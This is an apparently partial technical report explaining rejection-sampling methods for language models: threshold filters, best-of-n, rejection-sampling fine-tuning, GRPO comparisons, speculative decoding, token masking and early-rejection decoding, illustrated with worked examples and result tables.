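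This method takes less compute and its output always passes, but the output doesn't exactly follow the distribution of the filtered base model, because the second model determines the relative odds among passing texts. Asking for "amazing" in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts were less varied and the word tended to appear near the beginning.

### Keeping everything above a threshold

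A developer can turn any reward into a hard filter by keeping every completion that reaches a minimum score. In the four-completion example, keeping rewards of 2 or more gives C a probability of 0.75 and D 0.25. This takes five draws on average and has a mean reward of 2.25 and a KL divergence of ln 5 = 1.61 nats. The tilted distribution reaches the same mean reward at β = 0.66. Its divergence is only 1.14 nats because it still returns some A and B, but it needs 9.8 draws on average because it sometimes rejects C, which the threshold always accepts.

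A threshold that keeps the top 1/n of the base model's completions by reward needs n draws on average for each one it keeps, the same number as best-of-n. If no two completions tie, the kept completions are spread evenly over the reward quantiles from 1 − 1/n to 1, so they beat a fresh draw from the base model with probability 1 − 1/(2n). Their KL divergence from the base model is ln n.

| Average draws (n) | Threshold: win rate | Threshold: KL divergence | Best-of-n: win rate | Best-of-n: KL divergence |
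|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5% | 1.39 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 96.9% | 2.77 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 99.2% | 4.16 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

No rejection sampler with an acceptance rate of 1/n can have a higher win rate than the threshold. Such a sampler can make a completion at most n times as probable as before, and the threshold does this for the best completions and rejects the rest.

For a given divergence, however, best-of-n wins more often than keeping only the top fraction of completions. Best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time at a divergence of 1.40 nats, while keeping the top quarter wins 87.5% of the time at almost the same divergence. If we use each completion's quantile as its reward, the tilted distribution has the lowest possible divergence for any win rate, and best-of-n comes close to it. At a win rate of 80%, the lowest possible divergence is 0.617 nats, and best-of-4 has 0.636.

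A variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and returns the best, comes even closer to the minimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a gap of at most 0.007 nats.

To keep the top 1/n, the program also needs the right cut-off for each prompt. With one cut-off for all prompts, it may keep almost every completion for an easy prompt and draw for a very long time on a hard one. Best-of-n adjusts to each prompt automatically because it only compares completions for the same prompt.

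### Completions that the proposal never produces

None of these methods can return a completion that the base model never writes. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that even when only the reward matters, the tilted distribution maximises it only over outputs the base model can produce. In principle, a language model can produce any text, because it never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero. But if the right answer has a probability of one in a trillion, no practical number of draws is likely to find it.

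Sampling settings can narrow the proposal further. The acceptance probability exp((r − r_max)/β) is correct only if the candidates come from the distribution that we want to tilt. If we draw them at a different temperature, the same test samples a tilted version of the altered model. For the four completions, which open with "No" (A) or "Yes" (B, C and D), applying the test with β = 1 and r_max = 3 under three sampling settings gives:

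| Sampling setting | D's share of candidates | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.050 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.171 | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.183 |
| Top two tokens at each step | 0 | 0.190 | 0.344 | 0.467 | 0 |

The last four columns show the accepted samples. A temperature of 0.7 cuts D's share of them by more than a third. We can correct for this by multiplying the acceptance probability by the ratio of the original model's probability to the altered model's, and then finding a new bound.

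The last row can't be corrected this way, because the program never draws D. The total variation distance from the original target is 0.293, which is D's probability under that target. Eikema and colleagues show that when some outcomes are never drawn, increasing M can't bring the error below the target's total probability for those outcomes.

Liu and colleagues generated their 64 candidates at a temperature of 0.7, sampling each token from the 40 most likely, and their acceptance test doesn't correct for either setting. So even with an unlimited pool of candidates, RSO as they ran it would sample from a tilted version of this narrower distribution, not of the starting model's full distribution.

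## Training the model on the completions that pass the filter (from 2022)

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws and filters completions once, during training, and teaches the model to imitate those that pass the filter. The model then answers each prompt with a single draw, whereas best-of-64 draws 64 completions every time a user sends a prompt.

The chapter *Rejection Sampling* in Lambert's textbook describes four steps:

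1. Choose the prompts and train a reward model.
2. Generate N completions for each prompt with the starting checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights.
3. Score the completions and select the top ones.
4. Fine-tune the starting checkpoint on the selected completions.

The developer can then repeat the process from step 2 with the new model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to maximize the sum of ln P(y | x) over the selected pairs of prompt x and completion y, which is the same objective developers use to train a model on human-written answers. It does not use the rejected completions. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt as typical, since selection from fewer is noisy.

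### The filter also selects prompts

Lambert's example of step 3 has five prompts with four completions each, and these rewards:

| Prompt | Completion 1 | Completion 2 | Completion 3 | Completion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Taking the best completion for each prompt gives five completions with a mean reward of 0.76. Taking the five completions with the highest rewards in the whole table raises the mean only to 0.78. This selection includes two completions from prompt 3 (0.9 and 0.7) and none from prompt 5, so the model gets no training on prompt 5. Lambert warns that selecting across the whole table can favour easy prompts.

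The rule also depends on how rewards compare across prompts, which a reward model doesn't learn when annotators only compare completions for the same prompt. Adding 0.2 to all of prompt 5's rewards would leave every predicted comparison within a prompt unchanged, but it would put prompt 5's best completion in the top five.

A hard filter also changes the mix of prompts if the developer keeps every completion that passes. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 completions for each of 100 counting problems and kept those with the right answer. The model had solved 34 of these problems at most once in eight earlier tries. Those 34 accounted for 595 of the 7,961 completions kept (about 7%), and five of the 100 problems had no completions kept.

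In general, a prompt's share of the kept data is proportional to its acceptance rate. Filtering this way is still exact rejection sampling, but the target is the distribution of prompt-completion pairs that pass. Developers usually want the prompts to keep their original proportions. Von Neumann's sampler would achieve that by drawing completions for each prompt until one passes, which could take a very long time for the hardest prompts.

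Developers use several remedies that require fewer resources. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes a weather-reporting agent, keeps at most two passing attempts per question. It prefers attempts with fewer code errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses, so the kept attempts are not a random sample of those that pass. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) drops problems on which every attempt failed and limits the share of problems on which every attempt succeeded.

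It is unclear how much such pruning helps. When Chaudhry trained only on the 73 problems that the model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts, accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 69.6% when training on all 100. Re-running the test on another machine can change a model's accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so pruning didn't help here but may not have hurt.

### From STaR to Llama 2 (2022 to 2023)

In STaR, published in 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning and an answer to each problem, then trained it on the reasoning that had led to right answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, point out several differences from later methods. STaR generated one response per problem by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and it retrained the original model in each round instead of continuing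 from the latest one.

Greedy decoding makes a poor proposal distribution because it gives all the probability to one completion. If that completion is wrong, drawing again from the same model gives the same wrong answer. When the model got a problem wrong, STaR put the right answer into the prompt and had the model write reasoning for it. This reasoning comes from a different proposal distribution, and STaR doesn't correct for the change. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that, in preliminary experiments, models given the answer often wrote faulty reasoning but still stated the right answer.

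Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) in 2023. RAFT draws n random completions per prompt from the current model, keeps those with the highest reward, fine-tunes that model on them, and repeats. In the same year, Yuan and colleagues applied rejection-sampling fine-tuning to mathematics. They sampled solutions from models they had already fine-tuned and added the correct ones to the fine-tuning data. Meta also used the method in 2023 for its Llama 2 chat models. Training a model on its own best attempts is an older idea, which Yao and colleagues trace to "expert iteration", a reinforcement learning method from 2017.

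### When keeping the right answers is exact

Yao and colleagues show how this filtering fits von Neumann's scheme. Suppose the model first writes reasoning y and then an answer, and the right answer is z. The target is the distribution of the model's reasoning given that it ends in z:

Q(y) = P(y | x) × P(z | x, y) / Z,

where Z is the probability that the model gets the answer right. The proposal is P(y | x), the model's ordinary reasoning. The ratio of target to proposal is P(z | x, y)/Z, which can't exceed 1/Z, so M = 1/Z is a valid bound. The chance of accepting y is then P(z | x, y), the probability that this reasoning leads to the right answer.

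Yao and colleagues argue that the answer is nearly certain once the reasoning y is complete, so the probability of a correct answer, P(z | x, y), is close to 0 or 1 and a hard filter approximates the classical test. The filter is exact even without that assumption, because the model draws an answer after writing y, and that answer is right with probability P(z | x, y). Keeping y when the answer is right therefore accepts it with exactly the required probability, without calculating that probability. ABC likewise simulates data instead of calculating a likelihood.

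The kept completions are exact samples from the target distribution, but that distribution includes lucky guesses. If 5% of the model's right answers follow from faulty reasoning, about 5% of the kept examples will too.

### The step in recent training pipelines

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built fine-tuning data for its final model. DeepSeek first trained an expert model for each domain, such as code or mathematics, and then used rejection sampling on the experts' outputs to select the data. It wanted to combine the accuracy of its R1 reasoning model with shorter and clearer answers.

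*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used the step to train R1 itself, between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage generated several responses per prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Where fixed rules couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the known solution. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because it was hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples of reasoning, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation.

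DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on all 800,000 examples, so the model being trained was different from the proposal, the model that had generated the reasoning. Generating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples. Lambert writes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained with the same overall approach.

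*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for physical-world agents, also puts this step between two stages of reinforcement learning and restarts training from the pre-trained weights. The model from the first stage generates four candidates for each query. A language model then rejects those with poor reasoning, and the developers favour queries on which the remaining candidates agree. This preference removes some lucky guesses, but it probably also favours easy queries.

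*Marathoner* (2026) takes its candidates from a much stronger model. Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks using three agent programs, and the developers trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the 40,820 successful attempts. Kimi K3 can supply completions that the smaller model would almost never write, which filtering the smaller model's own output could not do.

*WHALE* (2026) instead uses only the current model's successes. The program samples several attempts per prompt, trains on those that pass, copies the new weights to the machines that generate attempts, and repeats.

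In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues call the method standard for training agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, leaving failed attempts out of the training data raised the share of bugs fixed by 2.4%.

A model can also learn from specialist models without filtered samples. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek again trained specialist models but replaced a later stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained generates its own text and is corrected using a teacher's token probabilities.

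### A filter that rejects almost nothing

The study of recommender systems from the start of the report, *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, shows what happens when a hard filter is too lenient. A teacher model, GPT-5.4, wrote the five candidate pieces of reasoning, and the researchers scored each by how much it raised the log-probability of the item that the user actually chose next. After fine-tuning on the selected pieces, every version of the model went through the same reinforcement learning. The ranking scores on the video games data were:

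| Reasoning kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the five | 0.0587 |
| First one with a positive score | 0.0594 |
| Highest positive score | 0.0746 |

The paper's text reports a 37.1% advantage over the hard filter, but these scores imply 26%. They also put the filter slightly above random choice, not below it.

The filter did so little because 94.0% of the candidates had positive scores. If this rate were the same for every user, the filter would move the distribution by ln(1/0.94) = 0.06 nats, while best-of-5 moves it by up to 0.81. A stricter threshold might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers didn't test one.

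### Retraining the proposal

In von Neumann's method, a better proposal lowers M, so each accepted sample takes fewer draws on average, and the target distribution stays the same. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning also improve the proposal, but if each round ranks the current model's own completions, the target distribution changes too.

Suppose fine-tuning is perfect, so that after each round the model's completions have exactly the same distribution as the ones it trained on. Let F(y) again be the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than y. After one round of best-of-4, the probability for a draw from the fine-tuned model is F(y)^4. A second round raises this to the fourth power, giving F(y)^16, so two rounds of best-of-4 produce the same distribution of scores as one round of best-of-16.

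Tilting compounds too. One round multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. A second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, for a total factor of exp(2r/β), which is the same as halving β. In the four-completion example, D's share grows as follows:

| Rounds | Best-of-4 in each round | Tilting with β = 1 in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.649 |
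| 3 | 0.962 | 0.858 |

Repeated rounds save a lot of computation. Three rounds of best-of-4 take 12 draws per training example, whereas one round of best-of-64 takes 64.

To keep the target fixed, the developer would have to correct for the new proposal. In the second round, the acceptance weight would be exp(r/β) multiplied by the base model's probability of the completion and divided by the current model's. After a perfect first round, this weight would be the same for every completion, so the program would accept everything and the model would stop changing. Without the correction, the model approaches one that always returns D. Restarting from the original weights, as STaR and DeepSeek-R1 did, doesn't prevent this, because a perfectly fitted model depends only on its training data.

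With a hard filter, every completion passes after one perfect round of fine-tuning, so further rounds with the same filter change nothing. In practice, further rounds can still help because fine-tuning is imperfect and training on some prompts improves the model on others. A prompt that had no passing completions in one round may have some in the next.

### The first step as a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in the direction that increases its average reward most quickly. This direction is called the policy gradient. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is the acceptance rate, Σ π(y) × r(y), where π is the model. Since ∇π = π × ∇ln π, the gradient is

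∇ Σ π(y) × r(y) = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇ln π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own draws, in which each passing draw contributes ∇ln π(y) and each failing draw contributes nothing. Fine-tuning on the passing completions follows the same gradient, up to a scaling factor. Yao and colleagues therefore describe RAFT as a special case of the policy-gradient method Reinforce with rewards of 1 and 0.

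The match is exact only for the first step. After that, the model has changed but the samples still come from the old one.

Suppose that C and D pass, and that the model has one adjustable score for each completion. It converts the scores to probabilities by taking their exponentials and rescaling. The first training step changes the scores of A, B, C and D in proportion to −0.10, −0.06, 0.12 and 0.04. A and B lose probability although neither is in the training data, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

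C was three times as probable as D, and this step increases its lead. If training continues on the same kept completions, the odds return to 3 to 1, since the best fit is 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D. If the program draws new samples after every step, as reinforcement learning does, C's lead keeps growing until every sample passes. Training with fresh samples may therefore change the relative odds of passing completions, even though the filter preserves them.

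### How it compares with GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also uses failed completions. GRPO draws a group of completions for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four completions passes, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every weight is zero and the prompt has no effect.

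Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, only how much the gradient varies from sample to sample. For a single prompt, GRPO's first step therefore points, on average, in nearly the same direction as RAFT's, despite GRPO's negative weights.

Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration the model answered 1,024 problems four times. They also tested RAFT++, which weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, with a limit on the ratio. This partly corrects for samples that come from an older version of the model. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests:

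| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce, rewards 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards. Reinforce-Rej, the researchers' own variant of Reinforce, skips prompts whose completions are all right or all wrong.

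RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without using any failed completions. When Xiong and colleagues changed one part of Reinforce at a time, skipping the prompts with only wrong answers helped the most, and dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes mainly from skipping those prompts. RAFT skips them automatically, because none of their completions pass the filter.

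Chaudhry found a much larger gap after training Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems and testing it on 300 new ones. With 100 training problems of mixed difficulty and 19,200 completions for each method, fine-tuning on right answers raised the model's score from 67.3% to 69.6%, while GRPO raised it to 78.8%. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, since Chaudhry tried nine configurations for fine-tuning on each problem set and used a single one for GRPO.

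Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of these, the fine-tuned models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. Chaudhry suggests that capping the completions kept per prompt might narrow the gap, because easy problems supplied most of the training data.

Another difference is that Xiong and colleagues drew new completions in every iteration, whereas for fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew them once from the base model and trained on them for several passes. On the 73-problem set, three rounds with new samples raised the fine-tuning result from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO's 77.8%. This gain isn't much larger than the variation between machines, though. Chaudhry didn't test fine-tuning with new samples at every step, which would have been closest to RAFT++.

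Some of the apparent benefit of training on right answers may come from formatting. When the models sampled answers at temperature 1, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. A GRPO run that rewarded the model only for clearly stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 60.3%.

### Loss of variety

Entropy, the average of −ln π(y), measures how varied a model's completions are. In the four-completion example, the base model's entropy is 1.14 nats. One perfect round of best-of-4 raises it to 1.22, because A no longer dominates. Entropy then falls to 0.79 after the second round and 0.16 after the third, when the model returns D almost every time.

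With a hard filter, the target distribution includes every passing completion, but a finite sample may miss some. If C and D pass, a batch of 16 draws has a 44% chance of containing no D. A model fitted exactly to such a batch would never write D again, so later rounds could not bring it back. Real models learn from many prompts at once and don't fit each one this closely, but repeated rounds still tend to lose rare completions.

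Xiong and colleagues observed a loss of variety in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy also fell much faster. After about 100 iterations its progress slowed, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Loosening the upper limit on the probability ratio kept the entropy of the Llama model more stable and improved its later results. The researchers infer that failed completions help maintain exploration. The results fit this inference, although entropy also depends on other settings, such as the ratio limit.

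Another measure of what training preserves is the number of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, Chaudhry's untrained model solved 98.0% of 100 problems, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. The fine-tuned models didn't solve more than the untrained one either. Both methods made correct answers more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model could solve, though the untrained model's high score left little room to improve.

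### More draws for harder prompts

Yao and colleagues change how many completions the program draws for each prompt. They aim to make the gradient as precise as possible for a fixed total number of draws. If prompt i has acceptance rate a_i and gets n_i draws, it has about n_i × a_i accepted completions, and its contribution to the variance is at most

G_i² / (n_i × a_i),

where G_i measures the typical size of the gradient from an accepted completion. The sum of these terms is smallest when n_i is proportional to G_i/√a_i.

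Suppose two prompts have acceptance rates of 64% and 4% and the same G. The rule gives the harder prompt four times as many draws. Out of 100 draws, the harder prompt gets 80 and yields about 3 accepted completions, while the easier one gets 20 and yields about 13. With 50 draws each, they would yield 2 and 32. The rule raises the harder prompt's share of the training data from 6% to 20%. The method also divides each prompt's contribution by its expected number of accepted completions, so easy prompts don't count for more just because more of their completions pass.

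Applied exactly, the rule would use most of the draws on prompts that the model almost never solves, including some with wrong answer keys. Yao and colleagues therefore add a term that reduces a prompt's allocation when its acceptance rate is close to zero. The program estimates the acceptance rates and gradient sizes from trial draws and updates the estimates every ten training steps.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the new allocation raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 36.4% to 39.6% for RAFT++ and from 38.1% to 40.4% for GRPO. On the 7-billion-parameter version, RAFT++ stayed at 49.1% and GRPO rose from 49.1% to 49.9%. Yao and colleagues report that RAFT++ learned two to four times as fast on the smaller model, measured in training updates. This measure doesn't include the computation used for the trial draws.

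## Accepting or rejecting parts of a completion (from 2023)

Rejecting a completion only after it is finished wastes all its tokens. Best-of-20 with 128-token completions generates 2,560 tokens to return 128. A program can avoid much of this waste by testing completions while the model is still generating them, but an early test can change the output distribution.

### Guessing tokens with a smaller model

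Speculative decoding tests single tokens and keeps the classical guarantee that samples follow the target distribution exactly. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, presented at a conference in 2023. A large model normally needs one run for each token, and reading its weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. But a single run can compute the next-token probabilities at several places in existing text. A small draft model therefore writes a few tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together.

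Write p for the large model's next-token probabilities and q for the draft model's. One round works as follows:

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, drawing each from q.
2. The large model computes p at every position in one run.
3. Going from left to right, the program accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If every token passes, it draws one more from p.

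Suppose there are only two tokens, X and Y:

| Token | Draft q | Target p | Chance of acceptance | Drawn and accepted | Drawn as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The program accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, and the totals match the target.

The general proof follows the columns of the table. The probability of drawing and accepting x is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The total probability of a rejection is the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens, so the probability of rejecting a token and replacing it with x is max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two probabilities for x gives p(x). Since every token follows p given the text before it, the whole completion has the same distribution as one produced by the large model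 alone.

The acceptance rule is von Neumann's test with M = 1, which is a valid bound only if p and q are identical. The accepted tokens alone would follow a clipped distribution, here 0.75 for X and 0.25 for Y, and the replacement step restores the probability that clipping removed. With the valid bound M = 2, the classical test would accept only half of the drafted tokens. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no rejection rule of this kind can reject less often and still preserve the target distribution. A program can compute the leftover distribution for one token because it has p and q for the whole vocabulary. For whole texts, it would have to sum over every possible text.

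Without the replacement step, the output distribution moves closer to the target but doesn't fully match it. In *Jackpot*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same acceptance rule in reinforcement learning, where one model generates the text and another learns from it. They consider the classical test impractical because M can be enormous when there are over 100,000 possible tokens. Their program leaves rejected tokens out of the training update and doesn't replace them, so the remaining tokens follow the clipped distribution.

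Speculative decoding saves time but usually adds arithmetic, because the large model also checks tokens that the program then discards. With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, each run of the large model yields 3.7 tokens on average, and the large model does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token. Leviathan and colleagues tested a translation model with 11 billion parameters and a draft model with 77 million. At temperature 1, the program accepted 62% of the drafted tokens and generated text 2.6 times as fast as the large model alone.

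Developers still use the method. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites instructions for using it in vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton, two programs for running language models. In *On the SPOT*, Shlomi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) extend it to diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text in any order. A small model guesses the order, and the large model checks several guesses in one pass. Both use the same random numbers, so the program can accept a guess exactly when it matches the large model's choice. This preserves the distribution at any temperature, and it sped up a model with 8 billion parameters by up to 3.4 times.

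### Why a filter at every token changes the output

Speculative decoding is exact because the large model supplies the target probability of every next token. A filter on finished texts doesn't provide these probabilities, and blocking tokens during generation gives a different distribution from filtering finished texts, as in the earlier example of the forbidden word.

Developers often block tokens anyway, by a method called token masking. At each step, the program checks every token in the vocabulary, removes those that would break the rule, and rescales the rest. Suppose a text can open with "The" or "A":

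| Opening | Base probability | Chance that the text passes | Product | Correct share | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% | 50% |
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 90% | 50% |

Masking keeps both openings because each can lead to a passing text. It then steers every text towards passing, so half the output opens with "The". Filtering finished texts would discard most of those that open with "The", so they would make up the correct 10% of the output.

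Masking can also lead the model into dead ends. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, where no word may exceed five characters. The model can write "30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it can't finish the word "mortgage".

### Correcting the token-level filter

The method of Lipkin and colleagues avoids checking the whole vocabulary and also estimates how much the filter has distorted the text. At each step, the program does the following:

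1. It draws a token from the model and checks it. If the token fails, the program removes it, rescales the rest and draws again. The first token that passes joins the text.
2. It continues in the same way until a second token passes. This token serves only for the estimate.
3. It estimates Z, the total probability of all the passing tokens, as (1 − ψ)/(n + 1). Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first pass, and n is the number of tokens rejected in both rounds.

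The first step samples exactly from the masked distribution. Lipkin and colleagues call it adaptive rejection sampling and cite Gilks and Wild, although it removes rejected tokens and doesn't use tangents as Gilks and Wild's method does.

Suppose the second token in the example decides whether a text passes. After "The", the passing token has probability 0.1 and the failing token has probability 0.9. The estimate of Z is then 0.05 in 90% of cases, 0.5 in 9% and 1 in the remaining 1%. These estimates average 0.1, the correct value, but a single estimate can be far off.

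The program writes several texts in parallel and multiplies each text's weight by its estimate at every step. Occasionally it drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones, a procedure called sequential Monte Carlo. Texts that open with "The" get an average weight of 0.1 and those that open with "A" get 0.9, which corrects the equal shares that masking gives them.

As in importance resampling, the result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many parallel texts. Even with perfect weights, drawing one of five texts in proportion to its weight would return "The" 15% of the time instead of 10%.

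Lipkin and colleagues compared the methods using Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of correct outputs:

| Task | No filter | Filter at each token | Filter on 10 finished texts | Weighted method, 5 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
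| Pattern matching | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

The weighted method helped most with planning goals, where it was also faster than filtering finished texts (2.6 seconds against 4.6). For database queries, it took almost twice as long as that filter and did hardly any better. In pattern matching, an output counts as correct if it passes, so the score doesn't measure whether the passing texts appear in the right proportions. Full token masking was feasible only on this task, where it took 6.9 seconds per text. Drawing and removing tokens took 0.13 seconds and typically required checking only two or three tokens per step.

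### The right score for an unfinished text

Rules about words or syntax can sometimes rule out a token with certainty, but a reward model's score for an unfinished text is at best a forecast. For a program to sample from the reward-tilted distribution one step at a time, its forecast must be the average of exp(reward/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the text. We can call this average the text's value.

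In the four-completion example, "No" leads only to A, which has reward 0, so its value at β = 1 is 1. "Yes" leads to B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its value is

0.6 × e¹ + 0.3 × e² + 0.1 × e³ = 5.86.

The base model writes each of the two openings half the time. Multiplying these probabilities by the values and rescaling gives "No" a share of 1/6.86 = 14.6%, which is A's correct share of the tilted distribution.

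Other forecasts would change A's share. The average reward after "Yes" is 1.5, and using e^1.5 as the value of "Yes" would raise A's share to 18%. If the reward model gave both openings the same score, A's share would be 50%, no matter how accurately the program tested the rest of the text.

### Dropping low scorers early

Speculative rejection, which despite its name is unrelated to speculative decoding, is a faster version of best-of-n. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. Each text takes up more of a processor's memory as it grows, so best-of-n leaves much of the memory unused at first. Speculative rejection fills it:

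1. Start far more completions than the memory could hold at full length.
2. When the memory is nearly full, score all the unfinished texts with the reward model.
3. Stop a fixed fraction of them, such as the lower-scoring half.
4. Continue the others, and repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever the memory fills up again.
5. Return the finished completion with the highest score.

The method assumes responses that score well early will also score well at the end. In one case, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to a request for help with stealing from a bank account. A response that began by refusing scored 2.92 when unfinished and 8.19 at the end. One that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 when unfinished and −0.50 at the end. Stopping every response whose score after 256 tokens was below that of the eventual best response would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and returned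 the same result. This cut-off is unknown until the responses are finished, so the method stops a fixed fraction of them instead.

On one pairing of language model and reward model, best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 processors to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one, in a similar time. GPT-4-Turbo also compared the outputs with those of best-of-120:

| Model | Win rate of best-of-3840 | Win rate of speculative rejection |
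|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

Sun and colleagues don't prove that the output follows the best-of-n distribution, and in general it doesn't. Completions that start badly and end well are rarer than under best-of-n with the same number of starts.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found that early rewards predicted final rewards better when the program tested later. On 50 prompts, the correlation between the two was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Testing earlier therefore saves more tokens but is less reliable. Sun and colleagues also found a positive correlation on 100 prompts, but expect its strength to vary from prompt to prompt.

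Even a filter that knew each partial answer's exact chance of success would discard some good answers. *PS-PPO* (2026) cut a model's solutions to mathematics problems at the halfway point and had the model finish each one 32 times. Of the solutions that had originally ended correctly, 16.9% led to a right answer in fewer than 80% of the new attempts, so a filter requiring an 80% chance of success at that point would have rejected them. When the solutions were cut at three quarters of their length, the share was 7.1%.

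Wording can also change the score temporarily. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model trained to predict final scores from unfinished text. For a question about the capital of Italy, the score fell as the answer began "It is" and rose sharply at "Rome".

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) tested reward models that score individual steps of reasoning. For one of them, scores halfway through a step explained 63% of the variation in scores at its end. Early rejection raised a Qwen model's accuracy by up to 3.5% with four candidates and 1.6% with eight. With 32 or more, the benefit was mostly reduced computation.

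### Testing one phrase at a time

Cascade reward sampling applies random acceptance to short segments, so a rejection costs only a few tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*:

1. The base model writes until its next-token probabilities become widely spread, or until the segment reaches a limit such as 32 tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far, including the new segment.
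3. The program accepts the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β), or always if the score r is above the threshold τ.
4. If it rejects the segment, the model writes another from the same point. Otherwise, the model continues with the next one.

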